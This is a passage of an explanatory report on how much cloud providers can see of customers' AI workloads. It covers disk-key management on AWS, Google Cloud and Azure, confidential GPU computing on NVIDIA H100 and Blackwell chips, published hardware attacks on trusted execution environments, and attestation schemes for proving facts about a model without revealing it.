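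The firewall had detected the mining without anyone reading the model's weights or prompts, but its alerts didn't show the cause. A provider with only those alerts might have concluded that a human intruder had taken over the servers, as the team initially suspected. The explanation was in the team's logs, which a provider would normally have to ask its customer for. A workload classifier might not have helped much either, since the servers really were training a model.

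A firewall can also detect mining relatively easily, because mining software usually exchanges recognizable messages with outside servers. But the fraudster's server only has to receive prompts and send back text, as the tutoring company's does, so a firewall may have nothing to flag.

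## Encryption and who holds the key

A provider that could read the fraudster's prompts would know a lot more about what the server was for. Encryption can keep the provider from reading them, but only for part of the time they are on its equipment. Engineers distinguish between data at rest, which is on a disk or in a storage service; data in transit, which is moving over a network; and data in use, which is in memory while a processor works on it.

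The small software company with eight GPUs has data in all three states. Overnight, its fine-tuned weights and saved conversations are at rest on a disk. In the morning, a user's prompt travels to the server over an encrypted connection. The serving software, which has already loaded the model's weights, decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model. The GPU then multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the prompt, which gives a meaningful answer only if both are unencrypted.

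Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in transit, but weights and prompts sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and an ordinary VM's hypervisor can read them there. Using a stronger disk key, or keeping the key in another country, does not prevent this. Confidential computing is meant to prevent it.

The provider may be able to read prompts even before they reach the rented machine. Many customers put a load balancer, a service that spreads requests over several servers, in front of their machines. AWS lists its own load balancers among the places where a customer can end an encrypted connection. If a company ends the connection there, AWS's equipment decrypts every prompt. The company can avoid this by ending the connection inside its VM.

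### Two keys for one disk

Cloud disks typically use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the files and a second key encrypts only the data key. AWS explains that its key service encrypts at most 4 KB directly, and that sending it only a data key is much faster than sending all the data. For the 140 GB model in the earlier example, the service handles a 32-byte key.

The key that a provider lets customers control is usually one that encrypts other keys. Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* states that customers' keys encrypt the data keys and not the data itself. The provider's systems still use the data keys to encrypt and decrypt the files.

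AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* describes how EBS, the company's disk service, handles encryption keys. When a customer creates an encrypted disk, the key service generates a data key and encrypts it, and EBS stores the encrypted copy with the disk. When the customer attaches the disk to a machine, the key service decrypts the data key and sends it to AWS's Nitro hardware. Until the customer detaches the disk, the hardware keeps the decrypted key in memory and uses it to encrypt and decrypt all data moving between the machine and the disk.

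According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, only one card in the server holds the unencrypted data key. Bare-metal servers use the same kind of card for AWS's disk encryption, so bare-metal customers who use that encryption still rely on AWS's equipment to decrypt their files.

### Keys that the provider manages

Providers manage the keys unless the customer chooses otherwise. Microsoft encrypts Azure's managed disks with its own keys by default, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service overview* lists Google-owned keys as the default for all services that store customer data. The provider keeps these keys in its systems, and its services use them whenever an authorized user needs the data. The customer can delete the files but can't revoke the keys.

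AWS says that nobody, including its employees, can retrieve a readable key from its key service, because these keys never leave specially protected devices called hardware security modules. But a provider can read a file without extracting the key, by having its own service use it.

A provider that manages the keys could generally decrypt stored files and hand them over under a legal demand. AWS's encrypted disks might be an exception, since AWS says its staff have no way to reach the data on them. That protection comes from the design of AWS's systems, not from who manages the key. When AWS receives a legal demand, it first tries to redirect the authority to the customer, according to its *Data Privacy FAQs*.

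### Customer-managed keys in the provider's key service

A customer can instead create a key in the provider's key service and decide who may use it. The key is still on the provider's equipment, and the customer has to let the provider's disk service use it, or the disk won't work. On AWS, the customer gives EBS permission to use the key. Google and Microsoft have equivalent steps.

Some customers generate a key themselves and import it, which gives the provider a copy. The main advantage of importing a key is being able to delete it sooner. AWS lets customers delete an imported key immediately, but they must wait 7 to 30 days to delete one that AWS generated. They can disable either kind at once.

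Google also let customers supply the key themselves instead of keeping it in Google's key service. Google Cloud's *Deprecation of customer-supplied encryption keys (CSEK) in Compute Engine* says that customers have not been able to encrypt new disks this way since July 20, 2026, and that Google will remove the option entirely a year later. Google recommends customer-managed keys instead.

Disabling a key may not stop a machine that is already running. On AWS, the machine keeps working because it uses the data key in the Nitro hardware. The customer notices the change only when the next attempt to attach the disk fails. AWS therefore recommends detaching the disk before disabling the key.

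Google Cloud also leaves the machine running by default. If the customer chose automatic shutdown when creating the VM, Google Cloud stops it within seven hours. Microsoft shuts down affected VMs automatically, and disk reads and writes generally start to fail an hour after the customer disables the key.

If the software company stopped trusting AWS and disabled its key there, its assistant could keep answering users, with the weights and prompts still in memory. To prevent this, the company would also have to shut down the machine.

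The log of key use has a similar gap. The key service records a request when a disk is attached and AWS's systems unlock it, but AWS notes that later reads and writes use the stored data key without contacting the service again. A disk can run for months without another entry, so the log can't show how often anyone read the files.

AWS's page on US access to cloud data, *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, describes customer-managed keys as "inaccessible to AWS" and says the company can comply with a legal demand only if it is technically able to. "Inaccessible" is reasonable if it means that nobody can copy the key out of AWS's devices, but AWS also runs the software that checks the customer's permissions and decrypts the data key.

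Changes to that software need approval from several people, and AWS says an independent group within Amazon and an outside laboratory review them. These controls make it hard for one employee to misuse a key. They are weaker evidence that the company as a whole couldn't decrypt a disk if a court ordered it to, which is partly a legal question. If the customer had already deleted the key and no copy remained, AWS could hand over only encrypted files.

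AWS also reports that, since it began publishing this figure in 2020, it has not disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. The figure doesn't cover content stored inside the country. AWS credits legal protections as well as technical ones, so the record doesn't show how much customer-managed keys contributed.

### Keys in an external key manager

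Some customers keep the second key outside the provider's systems. AWS's *External key stores* describes a service in which the customer runs its own key manager, for instance on its own premises. To decrypt a data key, AWS sends it in encrypted form to this manager, which removes one layer of encryption and returns the result. AWS then removes the second layer with its own key. Neither side can decrypt the data key alone, and the customer's key never leaves the key manager.

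Google Cloud has a similar service that can attach a reason to each request, and the customer's key manager can refuse requests made for reasons the customer hasn't approved. Google supplies the reason, so the customer has to trust that it is accurate. Microsoft requires customers to keep their keys for Azure's managed disks in one of Azure's own key stores.

With an external key manager, the provider can use a key only if the manager approves the request. The customer can disconnect the manager to stop the provider from unlocking any more disks, or destroy the key to make the stored data permanently unrecoverable. But AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that disconnecting an external manager doesn't immediately affect a disk that is already attached, so in this respect an external key protects a running machine no better than a customer-managed one.

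If the disk is detached, the provider can respond to a legal demand only with encrypted files and its own half of the protection. The authorities would have to go to whoever runs the key manager, which may not be the customer. Google Cloud, for example, offers a version in which a partner company creates and manages the keys. While the disk is attached, the readable data key is in the provider's equipment, and what the provider could hand over depends on whether it can access that key or the machine's memory.

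The customer must also keep its key manager running. If it is offline when the software company restarts its server, the assistant stays offline too. AWS advises keeping the key manager close enough for a message to travel there and back within 35 milliseconds. AWS also says that for most customers the risk of failures and delays will outweigh the security benefit.

### Encryption before upload

The customer can also encrypt its files on its own computers and upload only the encrypted versions. If the customer keeps the key outside the provider's systems, the provider then has neither the key nor the readable files. AWS supplies software for this, but the software can also use keys in AWS's own key service, which leaves the key that protects the files with the provider.

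This works very well for backups. The provider can hand over only encrypted files, and the customer can make them permanently unreadable by destroying its key, without the provider's cooperation. But to run a model, the software company has to send the key to the rented machine, where its software decrypts the weights into memory.

Disk encryption inside the VM, using tools Microsoft names such as DM-Crypt on Linux and BitLocker on Windows, has the same limit. The provider's storage system handles only encrypted data, but the VM needs the key in memory to use the disk. Someone who copied the key from there could decrypt the whole disk, including old conversations that the assistant hadn't opened that day. Destroying the customer's original key afterwards would not help, because the copy would still work.

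Some key managers can be configured to release a key only to a machine that proves which software it is running. This is useful mainly when hardware also protects the machine's memory, because otherwise the hypervisor could read the key after its release.

### What the provider could read in the example

The table shows what the provider could technically reach over a day of the software company's use of an ordinary VM, regardless of what the provider's contract allows. It assumes that the provider can use any readable key in its own equipment, which AWS disputes for its Nitro servers. The company ends encrypted connections inside its VM. In the last column, it supplies its key to the machine only when it starts the assistant.

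| Moment | Provider-managed key | Customer-managed key in the provider's service | Key in an external manager | Encryption before upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files stored, disk detached | Files | Files, if the key service decrypts the data key | Encrypted files only | Encrypted files only |
| Disk attached, assistant not yet started | Files | Files | Files | Encrypted files only |
| Prompt traveling to the server | Encrypted traffic | Encrypted traffic | Encrypted traffic | Encrypted traffic |
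| Assistant answering a user | Weights and prompts | Weights and prompts | Weights and prompts | Weights and prompts |
| Key revoked, machine still running | No customer key to revoke | Weights and prompts | Weights and prompts | Weights and prompts |
| Key revoked, machine off | No customer key to revoke | Encrypted files only, if the key service enforces the revocation | Encrypted files only | Encrypted files only |
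| Billing and traffic records, at any time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table covers disks that the company attaches to its server. Many GPU servers also have fast drives inside them, and the company might copy its weights there to load the model faster. Google Cloud doesn't let customers use their own keys for these drives. Google manages the keys and deletes them when the VM ends. On Azure, Microsoft uses its own keys for temporary disks when the customer turns on encryption at the host, and some older VM types don't encrypt these disks at all unless the customer does so. A company with an external key could therefore have a copy of its weights on a drive protected only by the provider's key, unless it also encrypted the drive from inside the VM.

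### Does holding the key make a customer invisible?

People often describe customer-held keys as if they shut the provider out completely. Lu writes that Microsoft's customers can keep their own keys, which prevents Microsoft from accessing the keys or the encrypted data. According to a Google Cloud post, Google can't access protected disks unless the customer provides the key to its external key service.

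These statements are broadly right about stored files when the key is outside the provider's systems and the disk is detached. They are less convincing when the key is in the provider's key service, because the customer relies on the provider to enforce the customer's instructions.

On an ordinary machine, customer-managed disk keys don't stop the provider from reading data while it is in use. Google's scanner for cryptocurrency-mining software, for example, can search a VM's memory even when the customer manages the disk keys.

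The claim is never true of billing and traffic records. The FLOP ceiling calculated earlier would be the same whoever held the keys, and encrypting a model before upload hardly changes how many bytes arrive. Using an external key manager creates more metadata, because AWS records measurements of its requests to that manager.

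## How confidential computing shuts the provider out

Even if a customer keeps its disk key on its own premises, its weights and prompts can still be readable in the rented machine's memory. Confidential computing uses the processors themselves to keep the hypervisor from reading that memory. The protected area of a processor is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and a VM that runs inside one is a confidential VM. For an AI model, the protection has to cover the CPU, the GPU and the connection between them. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, starting with an early-access version in 2023.

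### How a confidential H100 works

Suppose the software company compresses its model of 70 billion weights to 35 GB, so that it fits on one H100, and rents a confidential VM with that single GPU.

The provider first has to turn on the GPU's protection, because an H100 normally runs without it. According to NVIDIA, the host sends the GPU a command and then resets it. As the GPU restarts, its firmware erases anything left in memory and sets up a hardware firewall against outside access.

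The provider then starts a confidential VM on the CPU, which must be an Intel model with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD model with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a key that it creates for that VM alone. The hypervisor still controls when the VM runs and how much memory it gets, but it can no longer read the memory's contents.

The VM and the GPU now need a connection that the host can't listen in on. The NVIDIA driver inside the VM and the firmware on the GPU carry out a key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret without sending it over the link. The GPU also signs an attestation, a report of its firmware and settings, using keys that trace back to one NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory. The driver won't run the customer's programs on the GPU until the customer's software has checked this report or the customer has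 manually marked the GPU as ready.

In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of what happens next by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers and recording what passed between the VM and an H100. They found that the driver derives 44 keys from the shared secret. Different parts of the GPU have their own keys, and most have a separate key for each direction of transfer.

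The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so all data has to pass through an area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer. To load the model, the driver encrypts the weights inside the VM, then copies them to the buffer. The GPU fetches them, decrypts them and stores them in its own memory. Answers travel back the same way. The host can read the buffer, but all the data there is encrypted. If someone alters a message or resends an old one, the receiving side detects and rejects it.

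The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, so the firewall has to protect them. Gu and colleagues report that about 90% of the GPU's memory can be set aside as a protected region, which nothing outside the GPU can read directly. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt this memory because it is in the same sealed package as the chip, where it is very hard to tap.

**Registers and counters.** The host normally manages a GPU through its control registers, small storage locations that hold the chip's settings and status. Gu and colleagues tested how many of these a host can still read when protection is on. They read the whole range of register addresses on two H100s, one with protection on and one with it off, four bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads per GPU. On the unprotected GPU, roughly 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a value. On the protected one, only 1,042 did, and 99.78% returned zero.

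NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the remaining 1,042 values reveal anything useful. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain them. Few are left, and the host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but one badly chosen register could matter more than hundreds of harmless ones.

Protection also disables the GPU's performance counters, the detailed on-chip measurements that *Wave* used to check claims about models. NVIDIA turned them off, for customers as well, because they could reveal what a program is doing. A developer who needs the counters to speed up a program can use a separate developer mode, which the attestation report identifies. NVIDIA warns in its August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) that a GPU in developer mode already counts as ready for work, so a customer who skipped the attestation check could run a confidential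 model on a GPU with its counters exposed.

When the rental ends, the host resets the GPU, and the GPU's firmware erases its memory again. The keys disappear with the VM, so the provider can't save the encrypted memory and use the hardware to decrypt it later.

### Several GPUs at once

Many models are too big for one GPU, so several GPUs run them together and exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100 and H200, can't encrypt this traffic.

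NVIDIA offers a compromise for Hopper called Protected PCIe, after the standard connection between a CPU and its GPUs. The provider gives all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential VM. Data is encrypted when it passes between the CPU and the GPUs, but not when it passes between GPUs. An intruder who tapped the links inside the server could read the unencrypted data, although software on the host ordinarily could not. This mode works only on one type of air-cooled server, and the customer has to restart the VM to change the encryption keys.

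Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware at close to full speed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which one confidential VM uses up to eight Blackwell GPUs with all the links encrypted. The paper was published in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM.

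Software support came later. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one customer found that NVLink did not appear in an eight-GPU confidential VM. After a newer driver came out, a customer in the thread confirmed that eight-GPU B200 servers worked with full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists the B200 and the newer B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs this way.

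Blackwell GPUs can also do without the bounce buffer if the CPU supports the same standards. The VM and the GPU then exchange data directly over an encrypted link, without the extra copying. One Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000, has its memory outside the chip's package, and NVIDIA encrypts that memory as well.

Eight GPUs are enough to serve most open-weight models, but large training runs use thousands, spread over many servers. In these runs, GPUs normally use a feature called GPUDirect RDMA to send data straight to the network, bypassing the CPU's memory. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. Without it, servers could still exchange encrypted data through their CPUs, but probably too slowly for an efficient large training run. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to its Blackwell racks, would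 extend confidential computing across all 72 GPUs in a rack. That would help a lot with large models, although a frontier training run needs many racks.

### What the protection costs

Confidential mode slows down traffic between the CPU and the GPU. It doesn't slow down the GPU's arithmetic or its access to its own memory, because both work on unencrypted data. On early H100 systems, NVIDIA measured the CPU-GPU traffic at about 4 GB a second, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. At that speed, the company's 35 GB model would take about nine seconds to load. After that, the limit would hardly affect a chatbot, since prompts and answers are short text. A program that constantly sends large images or datasets to the GPU would slow down more.

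Each instruction to start work on the GPU also takes longer, because the driver has to encrypt it. The delay matters most when the GPU does many small pieces of work.

NVIDIA measured how much this protection slows Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs. The model is open-weight and has 397 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. NVIDIA ran it with protection on and off, with short prompts (1,024 tokens) and long ones (8,192), and with 4 to 256 requests at once. Protection reduced tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%. The loss was smallest with long prompts and 32 simultaneous requests, and largest with short prompts and 128 requests.

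NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance with confidential computing. Only two of the 14 test settings reached 98%, but the average loss was still small, at about 3.9%. For a company with eight GPUs, that is like losing about a third of one.

NVIDIA made these measurements itself, on one model, using serving software that it had helped to optimize for confidential mode. A customer with older software might lose more performance. NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper, for instance, list slowdowns of up to 10% with one version of the library that GPUs use to communicate, a problem that a later version fixed. The B300 figures also cover only inference, so little can be inferred from them about training, where GPUs exchange much more data.

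### What the provider still sees

The provider's billing system works as before, so the provider can calculate the same ceiling on the customer's FLOP. It can still meter the server's power and network traffic, since both pass through equipment outside the TEE.

In confidential mode, the provider learns less from the baseboard management controller. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in this mode block every management path that could reach a customer's data. The remaining paths give only anonymous information about the card's health. That presumably includes temperature, but their white paper doesn't list the readings, and it isn't clear how much detail about power draw remains.

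The customer can still read more of the GPU's telemetry than the provider can, because the driver and nvidia-smi run inside the confidential VM. In response to the *Energon* attack, NVIDIA advised switching off power readings on confidential GPUs, which suggests that confidential mode doesn't switch them off by itself. The provider gets these readings only if the customer installs an agent, as on an ordinary passthrough VM.

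| What the provider might want | Ordinary VM with passthrough GPU | Confidential VM with a protected GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Account, machines rented and hours | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw of the whole server | Yes | Yes |
| Amount, timing and destination of network traffic | Yes | Yes |
| GPU readings through the management controller | Yes, more slowly than in-band | Card health only |
| GPU readings through the driver | Only with an agent | Only with an agent |
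| GPU performance counters | Only with an agent | Disabled, except in developer mode |
| Contents of the VM's memory | Yes, on an ordinary hypervisor | No |
| Contents of GPU memory | Yes, on an ordinary hypervisor | No |
| Power to cut off the machine or its network | Yes | Yes |

A provider may still be able to classify workloads in confidential mode. The GPU does the same calculations as it does outside that mode, so a probe on its power cable should still pick up the dips that indicate training. The provider would want to record some confidential workloads first, because encryption adds work that might change the signal a little.

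Even in confidential mode, the provider may be able to estimate the size of the model. It can't read the encrypted data in the bounce buffer, but encryption doesn't hide how much data there is. A host that counted the bytes transferred while the company's assistant was starting could see that about 35 GB had passed to the GPU. As on an ordinary machine, that total would be only a rough guide to the number of weights.

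Network traffic is a bigger gap. McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of conversations from packet sizes and timing, which hardware protection inside the server doesn't hide. The company therefore still needs the same defenses as on any other rented machine. It must also end encrypted connections inside the confidential VM, not at the provider's load balancer.

Confidential computing makes the most difference on managed clusters, where the provider normally has the most detailed readings. NVIDIA has published a design for confidential containers, which runs a customer's containers inside confidential VMs on a Kubernetes cluster. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list support for single H100 and H200 GPUs and for H100s in the Protected PCIe mode. A provider that adopts this design still controls the cluster but can no longer see the software inside each confidential VM. It could see that software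 again by placing its own monitoring program in the VM, so customers have reason to check what else is running there.

Confidential computing protects secrecy and guards against tampering, but it doesn't guarantee service. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that a hostile hypervisor can cut a confidential VM off from the network or disconnect the GPU's power. A provider can therefore enforce its rules without reading anything. If a customer's payment fails, or a court finds that the customer is running a fraud, the provider can stop the machine. Doing so loses the contents of the memory, because the hardware destroys the keys.

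Providers also lose some tools that protect their customers, such as Google's scanner for cryptocurrency-mining software. The scanner would miss an intruder who broke into the company's assistant and started mining, although the provider could still see the mining traffic and the extra power use.

### Can the provider really not see?

Confidential computing hardware is designed to prevent the provider from seeing the prompts, answers and files being processed, but the provider can still collect most of the customer's metadata. Companies selling confidential computing often say that the provider can't see the customer's data, which is a fair description of the design only if "data" excludes metadata. For example, in an interview for *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026), a director at the AI company Cohere said that neither Cohere, the cloud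 provider nor the cluster operator "can see or access any customer data".

Even for prompts and weights, the claim depends on several assumptions.

Confidential computing requires the customer to trust the chip makers, NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, instead of the provider's hypervisor. Each H100 has its own private key, which it uses to prove that it is genuine. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) says that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of these keys during manufacturing. Customers can't check this, and anyone who kept a copy could build a fake that passes for a protected GPU.

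**The firmware has to be sound.** The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which stops the provider from installing its own. But signed firmware can still have flaws, and most of it is secret, so outside researchers can't check it for them. Outsiders can check so little that Gu and colleagues could not settle which of two security processors on the chip produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents and a company presentation gave different answers. The researchers don't think this question affects security.

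**The GPU's protection depends on the CPU's.** The confidential VM holds the model before it goes to the GPU, along with the keys for the connection, and has full control of the GPU's settings. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same research, concludes that anyone who breaks into the confidential VM has effectively broken the GPU's protection too. It lists eight papers since 2022 that found flaws in AMD's version of confidential VMs and four that found flaws in Intel's, the latest from 2026. Firmware and microcode updates can fix many such flaws, but the provider usually has to install them. A customer therefore needs to know that the protection is up to date as well as turned on.

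**The customer's own software has to keep the data confidential.** The TEE will not stop the serving software from writing prompts to an unencrypted log or sending them to an outside monitoring service. A flaw in that software could also let an intruder in through the network. The hardware keeps the host out of the VM, but it can't determine whether a program inside is supposed to be sending data to the internet.

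Confidential computing's protection depends on nobody attacking the hardware physically. NVIDIA aims to stop what it calls basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones, such as opening the chip's package and probing the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The CPU's memory is easier to reach because it usually sits on separate modules that a technician can unplug.

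### What the 2025 security analysis found

Gu and colleagues did not manage to read protected weights or prompts, but they found smaller leaks in the messages between the driver and the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the headers around it unencrypted in shared memory. A host can read these headers to see, for example, how many commands are waiting and how many pieces a message has. Gu and colleagues report that when a message has more than one piece, a host can infer the type of command with high accuracy.

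They also timed 4,394 small memory transfers over the life of one confidential VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. A host that measured these times could therefore roughly estimate how much data was moving, but not what the data contained.

A host might use such clues to learn more about the customer's workload, as researchers have done with packet sizes or power draw, but Gu and colleagues did not test this. They recommend encrypting the headers and making every transfer take a similar amount of time. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

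The researchers tested single H100s with AMD processors, and much of NVIDIA's software was closed to them, so their experiments provide little evidence about the encrypted NVLink connections on Blackwell. On the evidence so far, the encryption between CPU and GPU works as intended, but an H100 in confidential mode leaks a little more metadata than necessary.

### Physical attacks on the CPU's memory

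Three groups of attacks from autumn 2025 are more serious. All of them target the CPU side of confidential computing and use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and can observe or redirect the signals. Two of them exploit the fact that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so an observer can learn something by watching for repeats.

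*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025) describes an interposer, built for about $50, that works on servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard. On Intel processors, the researchers could use it to read and change data protected by SGX, an earlier Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole VMs. On AMD processors, they could defeat a confidential VM's attestation, so a tampered VM would appear untouched.

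Seto and colleagues (2025), in *WireTap*, also attacked SGX on DDR4 servers, with equipment costing less than $1,000. Just by observing the memory traffic, they extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. Someone with that key can produce false attestations that look genuine.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They extracted secret keys from machines using Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two technologies that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs depend on. Their equipment again cost less than $1,000. With a stolen Intel key, they could make an unprotected GPU workload appear protected.

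In the example, the software company might check an attestation that looks valid and send the key that decrypts its weights and prompts. The weights and prompts would then end up on a machine that the provider can read. The attacker would not need to break into the GPU.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent attacks requiring this sort of physical access, and neither promised a fix for the affected processors. Yet Nertney and Mandakolathur list among NVIDIA's goals that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". The GPU's encryption protects the PCIe connection, but the DDR memory belongs to the CPU, so NVIDIA depends on Intel's or AMD's protection there.

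Interposer attacks matter most to customers who use confidential computing because they don't trust the provider at all. The provider as a company has both the physical access and the administrator control of the server's software that the attacks require. A dishonest technician might be able to install an interposer but may not have that control. Outside hackers and other customers can't install one, and guards and locked racks should stop most intruders.

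The protection is still useful against a provider. An ordinary hypervisor could copy the memory of thousands of unprotected VMs by running a program, but getting around confidential computing requires someone to fit hardware to a particular machine. That takes time, leaves physical evidence and usually requires several employees to keep quiet. Routine inspection of customers' workloads becomes impractical, though a determined attack on one important customer remains possible. However, someone with a stolen attestation key might be able to fake protection on many other machines until the chip maker revokes the key.

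### Who offers it and who uses it

Microsoft Research's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes Microsoft's early work with NVIDIA to bring confidential GPUs to Azure. When NVIDIA declared single-GPU protection on the H100 ready for general use, the two supported hypervisors were Azure's own and KVM, which is open source and used by many other clouds. Azure and Google Cloud now both rent confidential VMs with an H100, Azure's with an AMD processor and Google's with an Intel one.

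Customers have to choose these machines, because the protection is off by default. On the usual GPU server, an ordinary hypervisor can read the memory.

The protection depends on a confidential VM, which a bare-metal server doesn't come with. A customer could install a hypervisor and create one, but would lose much of the simplicity that people rent bare metal for. Doing so would still be worth considering for a company that worries about the provider's access through the management controller.

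Cohere introduced confidential computing in September 2026 for Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer its own copy of Cohere's models on dedicated machines. Kerner reports that the service combines NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode with Intel or AMD processors. The confidential version costs no more than the standard one, which is consistent with the small performance loss NVIDIA reports, although Cohere might also be accepting a lower profit to attract customers.

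The service is meant to prevent both Cohere, which runs the software, and the cloud provider, which runs the machines, from reading the customer's prompts. Cohere plans to publish the code of its serving software so outside auditors can check that it doesn't keep or export prompts. Kerner notes that it isn't entirely clear whether customers can verify the protection on every request or only when the machine starts.

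Meta's Private Processing system, announced in April 2025, runs AI models for WhatsApp on confidential GPUs. Users can ask a model to summarize or help write messages without giving Meta access to their content.

Cohere and Meta both use confidential computing for inference, where it fits best because the model usually runs on at most eight GPUs, the inputs are small, and users' prompts are sensitive. Cohere's cloud provider can probably guess which family of models is running without measuring anything, because it knows its customer is Cohere.

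## What a customer can prove without showing its work

A confidential VM hides the customer's work from the provider, but it can also give outsiders reliable information about that work through attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software and settings the VM is running. The software company in the example could use an attestation to show that its server runs a particular program without revealing its model weights or its users' prompts.

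### How attestation works

Attestation starts with a measurement, which here means a hash, or short fingerprint, of a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash completely. As the confidential VM starts, the machine computes hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the program it is about to run.

The hardware then signs these hashes with a secret key that never leaves it. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The person requesting the report usually sends a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

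Next, a verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. The verifier can be the customer's own software or a separate service. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel Trust Authority as the independent verifier for Cohere's encrypted service. Intel also makes some of the processors that such services use, so a customer may be relying on Intel for both the processor and its verification.

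The last step is key release. The company's weights arrive at the machine encrypted, and a key manager elsewhere holds the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a design in which the protected program puts a temporary public key in its signed report. If the report passes the check, the key manager encrypts the weights' key with this public key, so only the protected program can read it. If someone has altered the program, the hashes don't match and the weights stay encrypted.

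Users can protect their prompts in the same way. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype for private chats between a laptop and a confidential H100. The researchers built it because they could find no ready-made code for the whole path. Google Cloud now offers software that lets a user's application check the server before sending it prompts that only that server can decrypt.

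How well key release protects the weights depends heavily on who controls the key manager. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a cloud provider that owns the key manager could bypass its rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the customer's administrator account could edit the rules. The customer also has to remove old versions of its program from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

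**Where the expected hash comes from.** A matching hash is useful only if somebody knows what the program does. People usually learn this by reading its source code, but the machine runs a compiled version, and compiling the same code twice can produce slightly different files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the code gets an identical file with the same hash. If only the model's owner could build the program, users couldn't be sure that the owner hadn't added a function that copies their prompts.

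### Who sees the report

Attestation reports normally go to the customer or its users. The provider can rent out, bill for and repair the machine without seeing them. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the provider's software checks that it is launching a valid protected program, but that program can load many models, so the provider learns little about the work.

A provider or regulator learns more only if the customer agrees to share a report or a rule requires it. In the earlier example, a classifier meant to detect training wrongly flagged about 303 of 9,900 honest rentals. Some of those customers might want to respond with a signed report that their server was running an approved inference program. The report would give the provider good reason to drop the matter without revealing anything about the prompts. A customer on an ordinary VM would have no such report to share.

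### What researchers have built so far

In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody could verify detailed properties of a workload, such as the type of training data or whether the developer had run a particular evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They proposed that providers might one day offer confidential computing services that let customers prove such things while keeping the rest secret, and engineers have since built some of this.

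| Claim | What the machine must measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An approved serving program is running | The program, the operating system and their settings | In commercial use |
| The model's weights have a particular hash | The weights, as the program loads them | Working prototype |
| The model got a particular score on a test | The weights, the test's code and questions, and the result | Working prototype with a small model |
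| The customer used a certain amount of computation | The work of every chip over the whole period | Proposed |
| A safety filter is active | The filter's code and rules, and the path every prompt takes | Companies have announced private safety checks; proof for outsiders is still a proposal |

**Test scores.** A developer may not want to show its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may not want to reveal its questions in case the developer trains the model on them. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides send their encrypted material to a TEE, which runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking hashes of the model and test to the score. When the developer later offers the model to users, a second TEE hashes the weights as they load and stops if the hash differs from the published one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to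 the prompt, the model and the score.

The prototype ran on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and used a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights compressed to 4 bits each. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary rented GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the 12 cents they cost on the GPU.

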